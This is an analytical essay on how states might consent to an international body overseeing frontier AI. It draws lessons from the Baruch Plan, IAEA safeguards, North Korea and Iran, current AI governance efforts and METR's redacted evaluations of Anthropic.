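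Withdrawal may reveal or damage other countries' trust in the state that leaves. *Exit from International Organizations* links withdrawal to lower investor confidence and a smaller chance of winning an elected seat on the Security Council. Other states also become less likely to sign new treaties with the country that left. John Kerry, a former American climate envoy, told Gelles and Friedman that other countries would welcome the United States back if it showed "no arrogance" and "a readiness to work".

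## What follows for a multinational body overseeing frontier technology

A body that oversees a dangerous technology can do little without the few states that have it, whereas an international timber group can carry on after the United States leaves. The states that have the technology also have the most secrets to lose by joining. Governments first faced this problem in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

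### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, with consultants led by David Lilienthal, published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. It rejected a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the judgment that such a system offered "no prospect for security". A plant that enriches uranium can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors in nationally owned plants would have to guess at the owners' intentions. The committee wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant in a government's hands would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

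The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. His main change was to add "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The earlier plan had deliberately omitted enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. Baruch (1946) told the delegates in *The Baruch Plan* that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

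Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home that Gromyko proposed to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had at the time.

The Soviet Union could not expect to win many votes in the United Nations of 1946. When the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December, ten members voted in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Without a veto, a permanent majority could have authorised a war against the minority. Baruch also had good reason to oppose the veto, since it would let a violator block its own punishment. But Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported in the summer of 1946 that some delegates privately called his veto clause "unrealistic".

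Inspection was just as hard for the Soviet Union to accept. Foreign inspectors would have travelled through a closed country, seen its military sites and found the secret programme that produced a Soviet bomb in 1949. The Soviet Union would also have had to reveal its uranium and its plants while the United States still had its bombs.

A better voting rule might not have rescued the Baruch Plan, because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on papers from Stalin's files, mostly about the last three months of 1946. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from these documents that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or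 desirable. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

### How states consent to nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects only what states have agreed to let it inspect, and states can accept further inspections through additional agreements.

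| Layer | What the state opens to inspectors | Which states accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific agreement | Named plants, materials or equipment, often as a condition of buying them abroad | Chiefly India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | All nuclear material in peaceful use, which the state must declare | Required of treaty members without nuclear weapons |
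| Additional Protocol | More information, and short-notice access to places where the state has declared no nuclear material | Voluntary, and in force in more than 140 states |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which open only the civilian plants they choose to inspection. The other members gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that this unequal bargain became possible once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

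Comprehensive safeguards depend heavily on the state's own declaration. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. They relied partly on intelligence agencies and informers, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for what a state has left out of its declaration.

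Each layer gives the inspectors more discretion, so a state that accepts the next one may be showing more trust, or it may only want to buy a reactor from a supplier that requires the protocol. Suppliers don't always require it. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, so the short notice would not help inspectors at undeclared ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

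The IAEA separates the power to find a breach from the power to punish it, which Baruch wanted to combine. Its board of 35 states can find a member in breach by a vote without vetoes and report the breach to the Security Council. The Council then decides on punishment, and the veto still applies there. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* criticises this arrangement because powerful states can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. That is a serious defect, but the failure of Baruch's plan in 1946 suggests that those states would not have joined without this protection. A finding has some value even if no punishment follows, because neighbouring states learn what to prepare for.

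### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992. Within months, samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

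The inspectors did their job by catching the false declaration. But the treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea claimed that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. If the test of trust is whether a member stays after a decision it dislikes, North Korea's consent had involved almost none. A longer notice period would have given other states more time to react, but would hardly have restrained a government already breaking the rules. The Jerusalem Post reports that North Korea was still expanding its uranium enrichment in November 2026.

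Iran remains in the treaty but has closed its most important sites to inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025, and nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since the first attacks. By the agency's count, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the 2025 bombing, and do not know exactly where it is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

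Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

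Both sides have a point. Iran is still a member, and the bombing did not cancel its agreement. But inspection reports show where sites and materials are, and a government that expects more air strikes has reason to worry about who will read them. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. A state could believe the inspectors are entirely honest and still fear the governments they report to, just as a Danish minister might trust NATO's supreme commander but not the American president he answers to.

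Iran's refusal is equally consistent with hiding the uranium. Other governments cannot tell which motive is at work, because the inspections that could help them find out have stopped. Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its parliamentarians debated withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), and the head of a parliamentary committee told the Russian agency RIA Novosti that several exit bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders.

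### Existing bodies for artificial intelligence

Governments have not created an equivalent of the IAEA for artificial intelligence (AI). *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for such an elaborate body and points out that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not even mention an agency. As of December 2026, AI oversight consists of advice, general principles, regional law and company promises.

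The advice comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. They serve as individuals, assess the evidence and report to an annual Global Dialogue of governments and others. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders, so a state risks little by taking part.

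The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, allows countries outside Europe to join. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but exempts national security and lets each party choose how to apply the principles to private companies. The parties review one another's progress in a conference, without visits from inspectors, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

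The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let it demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Union's 27 members agreed to these powers through their treaties and legislature. The rules also apply to American companies that want European customers, although the American government did not agree to them. They mostly cover models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

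The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by six companies to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Although President Trump signed it, it is not an agreement between states.

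In answer to a parliamentary question on 3 December, a minister said that Britain's prime minister had called for an international agreement around four "guardrails" and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*).

### Three designs for a new institution

Scholars have proposed many institutions with stronger powers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sorts possible institutions by function: building expert consensus, setting and monitoring standards, spreading access to the technology, and doing joint safety research. Three proposals differ sharply in what states would have to accept.

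*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from the IAEA and other security agreements. It suggests a broad agreement giving permanent seats or extra decision-making power to the states that lead in AI, and it discusses on-site inspections and hardware that would alert an international authority to unauthorised code. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation to certify states whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and might refuse to sell them chips. The research organisation Forethought published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* in 2025. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites together, with votes in proportion to investment.

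| | Members | Votes | Inspection | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | As many states as possible, with the United States and China essential | More power for leading AI states | Visits to data centres, access to code, chips that raise an alarm | The state sends inspectors home and keeps its chips and models |
| Certification body | Any state that wants to trade freely in AI | Each member enforces the shared standard through its own trade law | The body audits a state's regulation, not each company | The state loses markets and perhaps chips |
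| Joint project | A founding group that pays for it | In proportion to investment | Members see the work because they own it | The state loses its share but keeps what its engineers have learned |

The joint project is the closest to what Acheson and Lilienthal wanted, since the members would run the dangerous activity themselves. As owners, they would not have to rely on an inspector's guesses about work inside the project, but they would still have to find out whether anyone was building a rival system elsewhere.

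The certification body would get the most signatures, but they would be the hardest to interpret, because a government that joins to avoid losing its chip supply may have no confidence in the certifiers. Fewer governments would join an agency with inspectors but no trade penalty, though their consent would be better evidence of what they thought of it.

### Few capable states and many exposed ones

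*Governing dual-use technologies* calls the United States and China the world's two leading AI powers. If either stayed out, the other would be unlikely to accept limits that its rival could ignore. Each therefore has something close to a veto, even if the charter doesn't grant one. Giving these states extra votes would recognise that fact and might persuade them to accept other constraints. Intelsat began that way, with an American company holding 61 per cent of the shares. A permanent agreement later capped any member's vote at 40 per cent, so an unequal start need not last if the founders promise to renegotiate and then do so.

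Most countries have nothing to inspect, so their consent would be little evidence of trust. But they too would suffer if a dangerous system escaped control or helped somebody make a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* presents the argument of critics who fear that an exclusive "club" of advanced states would deepen global inequality, much as they say the nuclear regime did.

On the service conception, an outsider with few experts may have good reason to heed a competent body's warning that a model is dangerous. That reason does not entitle the body to decide how much danger the outsider should bear for the sake of other countries' profits. One remedy is to require two majorities for any decision about acceptable risk, one among the states that build frontier systems and one among the rest. Either group could then block a decision, which might prevent the body from acting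 when it needs to act quickly. Inspectors could reduce this problem by publishing urgent warnings without waiting for a vote.

A charter for such a body would also have to cover systems that nobody has built yet. Unlike a rule about uranium, whose properties are fixed, a rule about AI can be out of date before enough states have ratified it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Because a better training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. This open-ended consent with a safeguard works because the Union's members already share a legislature and a court, which rival powers do not.

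### When companies hold the evidence

Nuclear inspectors deal with states, which can order plant owners to give them access, but most of the evidence about AI is privately held. *Silicon Sovereigns* observes that organisations like the United Nations are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. Meanwhile, a few companies have given access to outsiders they chose.

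On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company that makes the Claude models. Governments have less time to regulate a technology that helps to improve itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held some fifteen interviews and took no payment. Its staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

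Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

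Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier, worse terms, which let Anthropic veto publication altogether, though the company made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic then announced that METR would have access like an employee's. It explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see it and publish their reasoned conclusions instead of the information itself.

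Anthropic had the power to suppress unwelcome findings but did not always use it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Still, METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent throughout, and METR could not order the company to do anything. In September, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British state institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

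A committee of the House of Commons soon tested those limits by asking for the unredacted report, which the company refused to provide on 4 December. In the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

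His distinction is right for an international body too. The IAEA keeps many of its reports from the public, but a member under inspection cannot strike out passages it dislikes before the board reads them. Anthropic has some reason to worry about leaks, though, because the Associated Press described the agency's confidential report on Iran the day member states received it. Governments that wanted to inspect frontier AI would first have to require companies by law to admit inspectors, and then protect the companies' secrets better than they have protected IAEA reports.

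### Staged consent

States could begin with a small commitment and add to it as they learn how the body behaves. They might first report their largest data centres, then invite inspectors to a few, and accept visits at short notice only after some years without leaks or unfair findings. The nuclear layers and Intelsat's provisional agreement both worked roughly like this.

Granting access in stages would help the hypothetical government that stood to gain 3 units from good inspectors and lose 9 to bad ones, and so had to be 75 per cent confident that the inspectors were good before joining. If access is divided into four equal stages and bad inspectors always misbehave in the first, the government loses only 2.25 units before it leaves, so it needs to be only about 43 per cent confident to join.

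This result would not hold if the inspectors behaved well for three stages and betrayed the government in the fourth. The government would gain 2.25 units and then lose 9, so it would need to be about 69 per cent confident in them at the start. Stages are therefore much better at exposing incompetent inspectors than patient spies.

Staged arrangements are also slow. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the founding of the IAEA, and only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. If METR's estimate is right, one company's models progressed about as much in the past year as they ordinarily would in two. A body that needed a decade to earn its second stage would be inspecting obsolete systems. Fixed dates for moving to the next stage would help, but they would commit states before they had seen the evidence, which removes much of the reason for having stages.

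### Reciprocal inspection

Rivals can also inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Each has a reason to behave decently during inspections because the other will soon be inspecting it. Such an arrangement can begin before the two sides trust each other, and years of uneventful visits may then give them grounds for trust.

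This suits the United States and China better than a system run by neutral experts, of whom there might not be enough. But even if each side made the same number of visits, the side with the better methods would reveal more. An inspector who counts missiles learns little about how to build one, whereas a good engineer who watches a training run may be able to copy it. Inspectors might avoid this by checking only how many chips a data centre has and how much electricity it uses, which would protect the secrets but could miss a dangerous experiment.

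Reciprocity offers nothing to countries without frontier AI, and it fails when relations are worst. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and inspections under it had already stopped. A multinational staff might be more likely to stay through a dispute between two members. It would also protect other countries against a private deal between rivals to overlook each other's violations.

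### Limited mandates

A body with a narrow mandate needs less trust. It might count advanced chips and check the largest training runs, but not regulate what models output or which companies may sell them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on rules for AI development that requires very large numbers of specialised chips, because such rules look comparatively easy to verify. A narrow mandate also leaves each country free to decide questions such as free speech and employment, where making its own choice may matter more than getting the experts' answer.

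The activities that are easiest to measure may not remain the most dangerous. Limits on training runs would do little about a model that became dangerous through a later modification that needed far less computing power, and a mandate covering only models on sale would have missed the use of AI inside a laboratory, which METR studied. The evidence on treaty compliance is another reason for caution, since states can have an excellent record of complying with a rule that achieves nothing because it requires little change.

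Members could agree at the outset on a procedure for expanding the mandate. The technical staff might propose covering a new kind of system, and the proposal would take effect after ninety days unless, say, a third of the members objected. NATO's Council uses a similar procedure, though there a single objection is enough to stop a proposal. No single state could block a change, and the staff would not have unlimited authority. But silence is weak evidence of consent, because a ministry with two AI specialists will miss things that a ministry with two hundred will catch. The body would therefore have to pay for independent advice to its smaller members if it were to treat their silence as agreement.
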